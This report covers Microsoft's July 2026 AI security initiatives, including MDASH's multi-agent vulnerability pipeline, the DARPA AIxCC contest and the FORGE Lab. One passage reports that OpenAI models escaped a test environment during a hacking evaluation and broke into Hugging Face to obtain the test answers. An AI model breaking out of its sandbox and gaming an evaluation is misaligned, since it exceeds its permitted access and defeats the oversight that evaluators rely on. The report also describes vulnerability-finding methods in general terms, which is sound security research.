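# Microsoft's AI security initiatives of July 2026

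## What Microsoft announced in July 2026 and why

On 27 July 2026, at an event in San Francisco, Microsoft presented several projects in AI and computer security. The main product was Project Perception, a system of AI agents that look for ways into an organisation's computers, judge which weaknesses matter and fix them. Microsoft also presented MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the first AI model it has trained for security work; the FORGE Lab, a research group; and the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), a programme that involves outsiders in testing AI systems.

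Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* covers four Microsoft speakers at the event. Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft Security, announced the new model and explained how Perception uses the company's data. David Weston, corporate vice president for AI security, demonstrated Perception on several security tasks. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of the Microsoft AI division that developed the model, spoke about its results. Taesoo Kim, a Georgia Tech professor who joined Microsoft to lead FORGE, described the lab's mission.

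Perception has red, blue and green agents for its three jobs, and its public preview was due to open on 3 August. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Latest Security Play*, called it the first major security product developed under Gallot. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash works inside MDASH, Microsoft's existing system for searching source code for vulnerabilities. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, reported that the combination scored 96% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known vulnerabilities. In August they added a note clarifying what that number counts. At FORGE, Kim and colleagues who won a US government contest in 2025 are trying to automate vulnerability research. EXTRA gives unconditional funding to 18 university labs on six continents and recruits specialists to help with testing. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the head of Microsoft's AI red team, had described EXTRA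 in a blog post on 17 July, slightly before the other initiatives were announced.

"AI security" can mean using AI to defend computers, which is the purpose of Perception, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and FORGE. It can also mean protecting AI systems themselves, for instance against someone who tricks a company's chatbot into handing over private data. EXTRA belongs mostly under this second meaning, although some of the labs it funds study how AI can help defenders, according to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Evidence for one kind of security is not evidence for the other, since a system may be excellent at finding flaws in ordinary software and still be easy to manipulate. Perception raises both issues because it defends computers with AI agents that can make changes to those computers.

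### The terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use to do something not permitted. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about. A disclosed vulnerability normally receives a CVE, a public identification number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. The developer writes a patch, a piece of corrected code, and customers install it. Microsoft releases most of its security patches together once a month, on Patch Tuesday. Once a patch is released, attackers can study it to work out what it corrected, and customers who have not installed it are still exposed.

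Many suspected vulnerabilities are not real. Code may look dangerous even though no outsider can reach it. Researchers therefore want a proof of concept, an input that shows the vulnerability is real by triggering it. In *From research to reality*, Microsoft's interview with him, Kim gave the example of a PDF viewer. If a specially made document crashes the viewer, the viewer has a flaw, even if nobody yet knows exactly what it is. An exploit uses the flaw to achieve something, such as taking control of the program. Kim stressed that the gap between causing a crash and taking control is large. This gap matters for every score and count based on crashes.

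An agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes a series of steps on its own to reach a goal. An agent working on code, for example, can open the files, run a test, read the result and decide what to try next. A harness is the software around one or more models that assigns their tasks, gives them tools and checks their output. MDASH is a harness with more than 100 specialised agents, so Microsoft's results for it reflect the combined performance of the harness and its models, not what any one model could do alone.

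Red teaming means testing a system, with permission, by attacking it as an adversary would. Foley pointed out that the colours are old security jargon. Microsoft used them for teams of people before it used them for software. Microsoft's *MORSE security team takes proactive approach to finding bugs* describes a group in which blue teams defend against the red team's attacks, and green teams use what both have learned to fix serious problems at scale.

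Perception's customers are mostly organisations with a security operations centre, a team that watches computer systems for signs of attack, sorts real alarms from false ones and responds. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, describes a case in which such a team had to judge an ambiguous signal. On 15 June 2023 the State Department's centre noticed unusual access to the department's email. The next day a rule that its staff had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated, rated it a moderate event and called Microsoft that same day. Over the next ten days Microsoft confirmed that a hacking group linked to China had been reading the mail.

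### The months before the launch

Gallot had been Microsoft's head of security for less than six months. She returned to the company from Google in February 2026 to replace Charlie Bell, and the security field changed abruptly two months later.

On 7 April the AI developer Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for unusually careful security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not make the model generally available. It gave access to a group of large technology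 companies, including Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

Two days after the July launch, *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) described what this was like inside Microsoft, drawing on internal documents and a recording of a mid-May meeting. According to a slide at the meeting, Mythos had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April alone. A manager told the engineers that the model had performed as Anthropic had claimed and that they were in "a mad dash" to fix what it found. Another manager, Hans Andersen, asked them to clear April's bugs quickly because Microsoft was assuming that everyone else would catch up by 31 May. In the published exchange, his listeners questioned that date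 but do not seem to have questioned the backlog.

Then, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report in August, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

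Google had already released a security platform with its own red, blue and green agents in May. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* noted that both Google and Cisco had made announcements similar to Microsoft's in the week before the San Francisco event.

### The case for fighting agents with agents

Microsoft argues that AI worsens an old imbalance between attackers and defenders. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to protect all the code, accounts and machines an organisation owns, and AI reduces the resources each attack takes. Suleyman and Gallot wrote that "as the cost of finding a flaw collapses," scanning occasionally and patching eventually becomes obsolete. In Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, Gallot also argued that methods designed for human attackers cannot keep up with attacks that run at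 machine speed, so defence has to run continuously and at machine speed too. Weston said at the launch that "you need agents to fight agents".

Continuous defence uses many tokens, the units of text by which AI companies meter and bill their models. Suleyman and Gallot called token cost "the real constraint for defenders", which is the reason for building a small, cheap model and saving the large one for hard cases. They also argued that Microsoft is unusually well placed to train such models because it collects more than 100 trillion security signals a day and has records of real attacks and repairs that nobody else can reproduce.

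Good evidence from outside Microsoft supports the claim that costs are falling, though neither Gallot nor Suleyman said by how much. Anthropic's results in April and the Hugging Face break-in both show that models can find and use serious flaws largely by themselves. They show less about what criminals can do today, because Anthropic had restricted its model and OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks for the test. The Hugging Face case also gives Weston's slogan some direct support, because OpenAI says Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion.

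It is harder to conclude from this that more agents will make organisations safer. In May, Microsoft's engineers already had more bugs than they could fix, and a better tool for finding them would have made the queue longer. This supports pairing discovery with repair, as Perception does, but it also means that the repairs deserve the closest scrutiny. Customers have most reason to hesitate over repairs, since a bad fix can break a working system. Weston accepted part of this, telling Axios that Microsoft expects customers to build trust gradually and that the company still has to "earn the right" to give its agents more independence.

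### Microsoft's own record

Microsoft has a poor security record, and its best-known failures rarely happened because it lacked a better way to find flaws. *Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw* (Dudley and Burke, 2024) describes a Microsoft engineer who warned the company in 2017 about a weakness in one of its products. He said managers agreed that the problem was serious but would not fix it quickly, partly because they feared losing government business. Russian hackers later used the weakness in the SolarWinds attacks on US agencies, which came to light in 2020.

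In the 2023 email intrusion, the attackers had a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm a user's identity. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but had put that off. The key was intended for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open business and government accounts too. The attackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its inquiry nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how the attackers had obtained the key. The Board judged the intrusion "preventable" and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It also criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the cause on its website for months after admitting to the Board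 that it was wrong.

Microsoft had already begun a company-wide repair programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. After the Board's report, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to put security "above all else". In its second progress report, covered in Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*, Microsoft put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months.

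The fourth report came out in the same month as Perception. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. In November 2025 Microsoft had counted 28 objectives, five of them close to completion and twelve well advanced. If the list is still the same length, the number at or beyond "significant progress" rose from 17 to 18 in eight months, and ten objectives remain short of it. The more specific numbers look better. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), phishing-resistant login methods now cover 99.97% of the company's user-device pairs, and it has shut down 1.4 million unused apps. These measures address weaknesses in identity and access, the area that failed in 2023. Both figures are Microsoft's own, and they count controls put in place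 rather than intrusions prevented.

Microsoft's leaders say the overhaul is producing results, as Geller (2026) reported in *Accountability, oversight and AI*. Uren (2026) had already concluded in February, in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, that the overhaul was fading. He argued that the company took security seriously only under government pressure, which ended once the Trump administration disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board. He also read Gallot's appointment as a sign that Microsoft now cared more about selling security products than about making its products secure, because Nadella's announcement dwelt on her experience in building and selling products. The launch five months later centred on a new security platform, which fits that reading fairly well. But the two aims are harder to separate than Uren allows, because Microsoft built MDASH for its own developers before offering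 it to anyone else. Kim said teams across the company, including those working on Windows, use it to scan their code before release.

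## The DARPA contest and the FORGE Lab

FORGE's founders became known through the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. DARPA wanted systems that could find and patch vulnerabilities in real open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, without human help once running. An earlier DARPA contest of this kind, which ended in 2016, used simplified programs in an artificial setting. Forty-two teams entered AIxCC. After a semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven finalists and awarded each $2 million. Microsoft did not compete, but it gave the teams cloud credits and lent experts to the organisers.

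### The task and the scoring

The final began in late June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *SoK* from the organisers' records and the finalists' code. The scored tasks used 24 pieces of software written in C or Java, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities in this software. They wrote most of these by hand, basing them on old flaws, so that language models could not simply recall the answers from their training data. Systems had 12 hours for tasks that covered a whole program and six hours for those that covered one recent change to the code. Up to eight tasks ran at once. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

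Points reflected how much work a submission would save a developer. A proof of concept earned one or two points and a patch three to six. Systems also received warnings from other software about possible flaws, and earned up to one point for judging correctly whether a warning was real. A team could gain seven more points by linking a patch to the right proof of concept or warning, or lose seven for a wrong link. The value of all submissions except these links fell over time, to half at the deadline. Teams also lost a share of their points for inaccurate submissions, almost nothing at 90% accuracy but 13% at 40%.

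### The results

Together the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal the shares were 37% and 25%. DARPA first said the final had 70 planted vulnerabilities and later corrected the number to 63, so older accounts show lower percentages. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12. Patches took 45 minutes on average.

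Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits took $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. The team's own report, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, gives these figures for the final:

| Team | Score | Planted flaws found | Points for patches | Correct submissions | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
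| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 171.1 | 91% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 101.2 | 89% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 110.3 | 44% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 77.6 | 54% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 54.3 | 95% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 14.2 | 89% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 5.4 | 43% | $7,800 |

The sixth-placed team found almost as many flaws as the winner. It came sixth largely because a bug in its software stopped most of its patches from reaching the organisers.

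DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison makes the systems look cheaper than they were, because the $152 in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* is the cost of any one success, whether a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a set of linked submissions. Dividing each team's spending by the planted flaws it found gives about $2,400 per flaw for Team Atlanta and a little over $900 for Theori. These amounts are still low and include patching, but they leave out two years of development. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, told Microsoft that the team used more than 100 billion tokens from a single OpenAI model during the contest. The final accounted for fewer than five billion, across all the models the team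 used.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of Team Atlanta's lead to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then nearly stopped scoring, probably because a Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space and crashed their systems. When the researchers tested simple methods on the 63 planted flaws in the laboratory, ordinary fuzzing found 34 and a basic patching agent correctly fixed 31. They concluded that a system that did only this, but reliably, would have finished in the top three. Kim directed the study and its lead author was also on his team, so they had an incentive to credit their own inventions. The finding is easier to believe because they credited sound engineering instead.

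### How Team Atlanta's system worked

The system, called ATLANTIS, combined three ways of finding flaws. One is fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer randomly alters sample inputs, keeps any version that makes the program run code it had not run before, and then alters those versions in turn. Fuzzing takes few resources and needs no theory about where a flaw might be, but it does badly when a program checks its input strictly. A program that accepts only valid spreadsheets, for example, will reject nearly every randomly altered file before the flawed code runs.

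Program analysis derives facts from the code, such as which functions can call which others. One form of it, symbolic execution, expresses the checks an input must pass as equations and solves them. The results are precise, but the work can be slow, and one tool needed several hours to analyse the database program SQLite. Analysis can also make mistakes. In tests on curl, it wrongly marked some code as unreachable, which would have ended the search there.

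Language models can read code roughly as a programmer would and infer what kind of input it takes. But they are expensive to run over a large program, and they make mistakes.

When a project arrived, ATLANTIS compiled it in several forms and set a budget. The contest supplied small test programs, each of which passes an input to one part of the software. A language model read each test program, identified what kind of input it took and chose matching samples from a library the team had gathered from more than 400 open-source projects. Other model-based components wrote scripts that produced more inputs in the right format. Several fuzzers then worked from these samples and scripts. When one found an input that reached new code, ATLANTIS passed it to the others. The system replaced any fuzzer that kept failing with a more stable one.

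ATLANTIS used program analysis to help allocate computing time. In tasks about a code change, it compiled each test program with and without the change. If the two results were identical, it stopped using that test program, which could not reach the new code. In Java projects, it listed where the code called security-sensitive functions, traced paths to those calls and had a language model write inputs to follow those paths.

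After an input caused a crash, ATLANTIS ran it again to confirm the crash and compared the crash with earlier ones to remove duplicates. It then sent the input, as proof of the bug, to eight patching agents. The agents had different designs because the team expected each to succeed where others failed. The system accepted a patch if the software still compiled, passed its own tests and no longer crashed on that input. It then linked the patch to the proof and submitted both.

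### What each technique added

In the laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues, fuzzing alone found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where programs often require more complex inputs. Six of the seven finalists found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, and the researchers attribute this mainly to language models. The models could write a PDF with an embedded form, or an input that would still trigger the flaw after the program had decompressed it. They were especially good at reading a recent code change and writing an input to test the new code.

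Teams still relied heavily on fuzzing. The team 42-b3yond-6ug used language models only to assist its fuzzers, and it found 41 planted flaws. Fuzzers and language models could also build on each other's results. Fuzzers could start from a model's input that almost triggered a flaw, and a model could try to complete a fuzzer's input that reached suspicious code without causing a crash. ATLANTIS passed inputs in both directions. Its most productive module, which combined fuzzing with language models at several levels, supplied 84 of the system's 118 confirmed proofs, though the logs used for this count are incomplete.

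The evidence for program analysis is weaker. Two finalists, including Team Atlanta, used it to steer fuzzers towards particular lines of code, but in the tasks about code changes this found nothing that the other systems had missed. Its main value was probably saving effort. Kim made a similar point to Microsoft about MDASH, saying that conventional tools can map a program's structure far faster and more cheaply than a language model that must read every file.

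Some flaws were too hard for everyone. Two of them required inputs that would still work after several steps of scrambling or encryption, and the models' small errors added up over those steps.

Patching was less dependable than the scores suggest. Experts who reviewed Team Atlanta's patches by hand found that about 16% were wrong. General-purpose tools did worse. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running a model from February 2025. Reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches it produced that passed every automatic check. Some bad patches hid the crash without fixing its cause. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Today's models would very likely make fewer such errors, but their patches could still pass the tests and be wrong.

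### From Team Atlanta to Microsoft

Kim joined Microsoft around the start of 2026 and is on leave from his professorship at Georgia Tech. He told Microsoft that "several members of the team" came with him, drawn by the chance to work on Windows and on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site. The ATLANTIS report has 46 authors, and three of them, Kim, Cen Zhang and Dongkwan Kim, list Microsoft as an employer in the later study of the contest, though more may well have joined.

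The newcomers worked in a group called Autonomous Code Security. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that several of its members came from Team Atlanta.

Autonomous Code Security built MDASH before FORGE existed under that name, although Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* credits FORGE. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), which introduced MDASH on 12 May, presents it as the work of Autonomous Code Security. Microsoft's engineers were already using it by then. In the interview published with the July launch, Kim still spoke of FORGE as something "we're launching". Georgia Tech's version is understandable, since Kim and other Team Atlanta veterans belonged to both groups.

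### What FORGE is for

FORGE stands for Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation, though Georgia Tech's article and an early copy of Microsoft's interview with Kim give the last word as "Exploration". "Offensive" means that the researchers look for flaws as an attacker would, so that they can be fixed. At the launch, Kim described the mission as moving from "AI‑assisted vulnerability discovery to autonomous security research", Infosecurity Magazine reported. In AI-assisted work, people direct the tools and check the results, and Kim wants to automate those steps too.

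Kim told Microsoft about two projects. One would automatically turn a crash into a working exploit. The exploit would show how serious the flaw is, and the system could run it against a proposed patch to check whether it still works. This would catch patches that leave the flaw exploitable, but not those that block the attack and break something else, like the one that spoiled the image colours. The other project would extend the search to programs whose source code is not available, such as many Windows device drivers. He also named two kinds of flaw that remain hard for these systems: leaks through a program's timing or other side effects, and departures from a formal technical standard.

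### What FORGE has published

FORGE has published little so far, mainly three research posts from October and November 2026 and a public list of the CVEs it has obtained. *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026) covers the lab's expansion from Windows to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

*Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes flaws that FORGE found using Hyenas, the lab's research version of MDASH. Rust is a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, a common source of vulnerabilities, but its standard library contains "unsafe" sections, where the programmer has to guarantee what the language normally enforces. FORGE found cases in which these guarantees failed, so that even code written entirely in safe Rust could have memory errors. Bae traced the flaws to three mistaken assumptions: that other code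 would not stop abruptly with an error, that components supplied by users would behave correctly, and that the underlying system would too.

The most substantial results concern Linux. FORGE sent 59 bug reports to the kernel's developers, who had accepted 38 fixes by 11 November (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). Thirty-three of the flaws received CVEs. The fixes needed the approval of Linux's maintainers, so they are better evidence than a score that Microsoft calculates for itself. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine, so at least some of the flaws allow much more than a crash. But the research is still AI-assisted, and autonomous research remains a goal. Zhang describes researchers using MDASH to investigate the kernel, and discusses how hard it is to turn AI-generated findings into confirmed vulnerabilities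 and accepted fixes.

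## MDASH, the system that searches code for vulnerabilities

When Microsoft announced MDASH in May 2026, its own engineers and a small group of customers were testing it. Microsoft pointed out that language models learn from a great deal of open-source code like that in the DARPA contest, but Windows code is private, so a model has to infer the internal rules it follows. False alarms also waste engineers' time, because an engineer must investigate each finding and, if it is real, prepare a fix for a Patch Tuesday. Three of MDASH's five stages therefore only check and sort what the initial search found.

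Team Atlanta's system relied heavily on running programs until they crashed. MDASH starts by reading the code and leaves the crash until last.

### The five stages

MDASH takes in a project's source code and its change history. In the first stage, called prepare, it indexes the code so that later agents can look up how the parts connect. It also uses the past changes to map the attack surface (the places where outside data enters the program) and to draw up a threat model, which describes how someone might attack those places. The map is meant to keep later agents from analyzing code that no attacker can influence.

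In the scan stage, agents called auditors read the parts of the code that look promising and write up candidate findings, each with a hypothesis about the flaw and the evidence for it. Most auditors each look for one kind of flaw. Kim told Microsoft that a general request to find bugs works slowly, because the model has to figure out what the user would count as a bug. One long instruction covering every kind of flaw doesn't help either, because the model gets distracted checking each piece of code against all of them. It does better with a narrow request, such as finding something similar to a particular past vulnerability.

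Microsoft built its specialised agents by studying past CVEs and their patches. When the team finds a kind of flaw that the existing agents miss, it uses a research agent to turn the examples into a new specialist, which it can add without changing the rest of the system. A general-purpose model also runs on every scan, and Kim said it catches more than half of the bugs. He described these as relatively shallow, or located in the weakest parts of the code. The 100-odd specialists therefore account for a minority of the bugs found, though probably the more difficult ones.

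Auditors are meant to find as much as possible, so they also produce many false findings that look plausible. The validate stage is meant to remove these. A second group of agents, the debaters, argues for and against each finding. They consider whether an attacker could reach the suspect code and whether reaching it would do any harm. The debate gives findings different levels of confidence, and MDASH drops those the debaters refute.

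Next, the dedupe stage merges findings that describe the same flaw in different words. Duplicates are likely when dozens of auditors read the same code. Under one test, MDASH treats two findings as the same flaw if a single patch would fix both.

The last stage, prove, tries to write an input that triggers the flaw and then runs the program on it. For C and C++ programs, MDASH can use AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory, even if the program would otherwise have kept running normally. Kim said that a proof has to settle whether outside data can reach the faulty code and whether that data can meet all the conditions that trigger the flaw, two questions that ordinary scanners leave open. An engineer can then use the input to reproduce the problem instead of trusting the argument that it exists.

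Microsoft says that the stage builds inputs to prove a flaw only where the type of flaw permits it, so some findings must still depend on the debate and on human review. For instance, a mistake that lets someone skip a security check may never cause a crash.

### Why the models argue

MDASH uses a panel of models, and its operators can change which models are on it. In the version Microsoft described in May, a leading model did the most demanding reasoning. Distilled models, which are smaller, cheaper models trained on the output of larger ones, handled much of the debating. A second leading model gave an independent opinion.

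Kim traced the debate to his experience of reporting bugs. Developers often respond at first that the behavior is intended and documented. His team therefore had one agent play the defensive developer and another play an exploit writer who argues that the problem is worth fixing. If the agents agree, the finding moves on with high confidence. Otherwise, MDASH marks it as less certain and the later stages put more effort into checking it.

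As a hypothetical example, suppose the auditors produce 100 findings, of which 20 are real, and the debate removes 90% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. That leaves 18 real findings and eight false ones, which raises the share that are real from 20% to 69%. However, two real flaws are discarded, and nobody will look at them again. When Microsoft studied its results on CyberGym, it found that the debaters had dismissed some flaws that the auditors had correctly identified.

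The gain also depends on the debaters making different mistakes from the auditors. A model that misreads a piece of code may well misread it the same way when checking its own work. This is a good reason to use models from more than one family, though models that learned from similar public code could still make some of the same mistakes.

### One flaw across six files

Before two computers can open a private connection, such as one between an employee's laptop and an office network, they have to agree on encryption keys. IKEv2 is a standard procedure for doing so. The Windows service that handles it runs with very high privileges. In April 2026, Microsoft patched a critical flaw in that service, CVE-2026-33824, that could have let an outsider without an account run code on the machine.

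The flaw was a double-free, an error in which a program releases the same block of memory twice. A program requests a block when it needs memory, keeps track of it by its address, and releases it after use so that other parts of the program can have it. If the program makes a byte-for-byte copy of a record containing that address, both records refer to the same block, and the program needs a rule for which record's cleanup should release the block. The Windows service made such a copy without a rule, so it released the block twice when it later cleaned up both records. A double-free can corrupt the program's memory, and attackers can sometimes use the corruption to take control.

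The code involved was spread over six files. One made the copy, and two others contained the two releases. Each piece looked normal in isolation, since programs often copy records and should release memory after use. The best evidence of a mistake was that another file contained a correct version of the same operation, including the missing step. An agent reading only the file with the faulty copy would have had nothing to compare it with.

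In MDASH, the prepare stage supplies the index that links such files. An auditor that specialises in this kind of error can then compare the two copies and report the missing step. Debaters argue over whether both releases can really affect the same block and whether an outsider could cause this. Several auditors might report the flaw from different places, such as the copy and the second release, and the dedupe stage would merge their reports because one patch fixes them all. The prove stage would then try to trigger the double release while a memory checker runs. Microsoft specifically credited the auditors and the debate in this case. The roles described here for the other stages are inferred from MDASH's general design.

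Microsoft described a second flaw in similar detail, in the part of Windows that handles internet traffic. The code gave up its claim to a shared record and then used the record again, when another part of the system might already have released the memory. Here too, code elsewhere performed the same operation in the correct order. Both cases support the idea that comparing distant pieces of code is a productive way to search for flaws. Microsoft also argued that systems built on a single model miss such flaws. It is plausible that they would do worse, but Microsoft reported no trial in which one of them examined the same code.

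### What plugins add

Experts can write plugins that give MDASH knowledge its models lack. A plugin might describe the rules for sharing data between parts of the Windows kernel, or the sequence of states in a video decoder. The Windows team also connected its own code analysis database to MDASH.

Microsoft's main example concerns the Common Log File System, a Windows component that programs use to keep logs. The component strictly checks the structure of log files, which causes the same difficulty that fuzzers had in the DARPA contest. Microsoft wrote a plugin that encodes the format and the checks. Given a candidate finding, the plugin can build a log file that passes the checks and tests the suspect code. Such a plugin solves the problem for only one component, and writing it takes someone who knows that component well.

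Microsoft presents MDASH as a lasting investment. When a better model appears, users can test it against the current panel by changing a setting, and they keep their plugins and other adjustments. The company's slogan is that the model is one input and "the system is the product". However, customers may find it hard at first to match the results Microsoft gets on its own code, since they will not yet have written any plugins.

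### Microsoft's internal tests

Microsoft reported three tests on its own code. The first used StorageDrive, a sample device driver that the company gives to security researchers in job interviews. It contains 21 planted vulnerabilities, including errors in handling memory, numbers and locks. Microsoft has never published the driver, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. With its default settings, MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms.

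In the other two tests, Microsoft took old versions of two heavily reviewed Windows components, from before it had patched certain vulnerabilities, and checked whether MDASH would have found them. The cases covered five years.

| Test | Known flaws | Found | Lowest true rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StorageDrive, planted flaws | 21 | 100% | about 84% |
| clfs.sys (log files), past cases | 28 | 96% | about 82% |
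| tcpip.sys (internet traffic), past cases | 7 | 100% | about 59% |

The last column is the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in small samples. The calculation assumes that the flaws were a random sample of those MDASH might encounter. They were not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The StorageDrive test is the cleanest of the three because the code was private and the settings were standard. But it was a single run, and a system that includes language models may give different results the next time. Interview exercises also use planted flaws that a good candidate can find within a reasonable time, while real flaws in Windows have survived years of expert review. Microsoft concluded that MDASH "can approximate professional offensive researchers", but it did not say how the human candidates had done on the same driver.

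The past cases are more realistic because these flaws escaped review for a time, but the system may already have had some of the answers. Security researchers often publish detailed analyses of Windows flaws after Microsoft patches them, and these may have been in the models' training data. Microsoft also built its specialised agents from past CVEs and patches, and did not say whether it had excluded the 35 test cases. For the log component, the system also had the plugin.

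Recall, the share of known flaws that a system finds, also does not account for false alarms. A scanner that flagged every line of code would have perfect recall but be useless. Microsoft gave a count of false alarms for StorageDrive but not for the two Windows components. It wrote that these tests show MDASH would have been useful in the past but do not predict how much it will find in the future. It said the new flaws MDASH had found were a better guide to that.

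### The flaws found in use

The May announcement listed 16 new CVEs that Microsoft's teams had found using MDASH. Ten were in tcpip.sys, and the rest were in other, mostly networking components, such as those that look up internet addresses and check logins. Microsoft rated four of them critical, and all four could let an attacker run code remotely. Six others could only disable a service or machine. An attacker could reach most of the 16 over a network without logging in. Microsoft presented the group as part of that day's Patch Tuesday, although it had patched at least two, including the double-free, in April.

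Microsoft said the findings came from a close collaboration between the team that built MDASH and two groups of Windows security specialists, but it did not say how much of the work the specialists did. The findings are still stronger evidence of MDASH's usefulness than any of the three tests, because they were real flaws in important code that Microsoft had to fix.

Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark*, published on 17 June, reported ten more vulnerabilities. Three were in Hyper-V, which lets one computer run several isolated virtual machines. Others were in the Windows kernel, the remote desktop program and Active Directory, which manages the accounts in an organisation's network. Seven of the ten could let an attacker run code remotely, and two scored 9.8 out of 10 on the industry's usual severity scale. By then, engineers working on Windows, the Azure cloud service and identity systems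 were using MDASH.

All ten were familiar kinds of programming error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), published in May, similarly reported that AI was finding mostly well-understood types of vulnerability in code the company had already studied closely. MDASH seems to extend the reach of known methods more than it discovers new kinds of weakness.

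The two lists are a small part of what Microsoft patched. The June group made up 5% of that month's 200 fixes. In July the total rose to 570, and Windows Central noted that Microsoft had not said MDASH found all of them. Microsoft certainly had other sources. Its note in May also credited outside researchers who work with AI, and Anthropic's Mythos had by then found hundreds of bugs in SharePoint. In November, Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Microsoft attributed the recent surge to advances in AI generally. So MDASH's share of the later totals is unknown. Outside Microsoft's products, the best evidence is still the Linux work by Zhang and FORGE.

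### The changes in June

Microsoft said in June that it had rebuilt the whole pipeline based on customer feedback, internal tests and its results on CyberGym. Most of the improvement came in the first two stages.

The first change concerns scope. A project usually contains both the code that someone wants to check and other code that it depends on. Previously, MDASH could confuse the two because it relied on where the code came from. It now separates them by their role in the program, so later stages can focus on the code being checked.

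The new version also models threats more completely. It is better at recognising where untrusted data comes in, including some places outside the main code. For example, a project's developers often write small programs for fuzzing it, and these show which functions they expect to receive hostile input.

A third change made the call graph more reliable. The call graph records which functions call which others, and several stages depend on it. If a link is missing, the debaters may conclude that no attacker can reach a flaw and dismiss a correct finding.

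Finally, MDASH now filters out specialised agents that are clearly irrelevant to the code it is searching. An agent that looks for errors in releasing memory, for instance, is of little use on code in a language that releases memory automatically. Filtering reduces computing costs, but too strict a filter would bring back the gaps in coverage that the specialised agents are meant to fill.

Proving vulnerabilities remained the main bottleneck, both in real use and on the benchmark. Inputs with complex structures were hard to write, and some programs were hard even to compile. Microsoft turned to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and already has working builds and sample inputs for them. This would bring MDASH closer to the system that Kim's team had entered in the contest.

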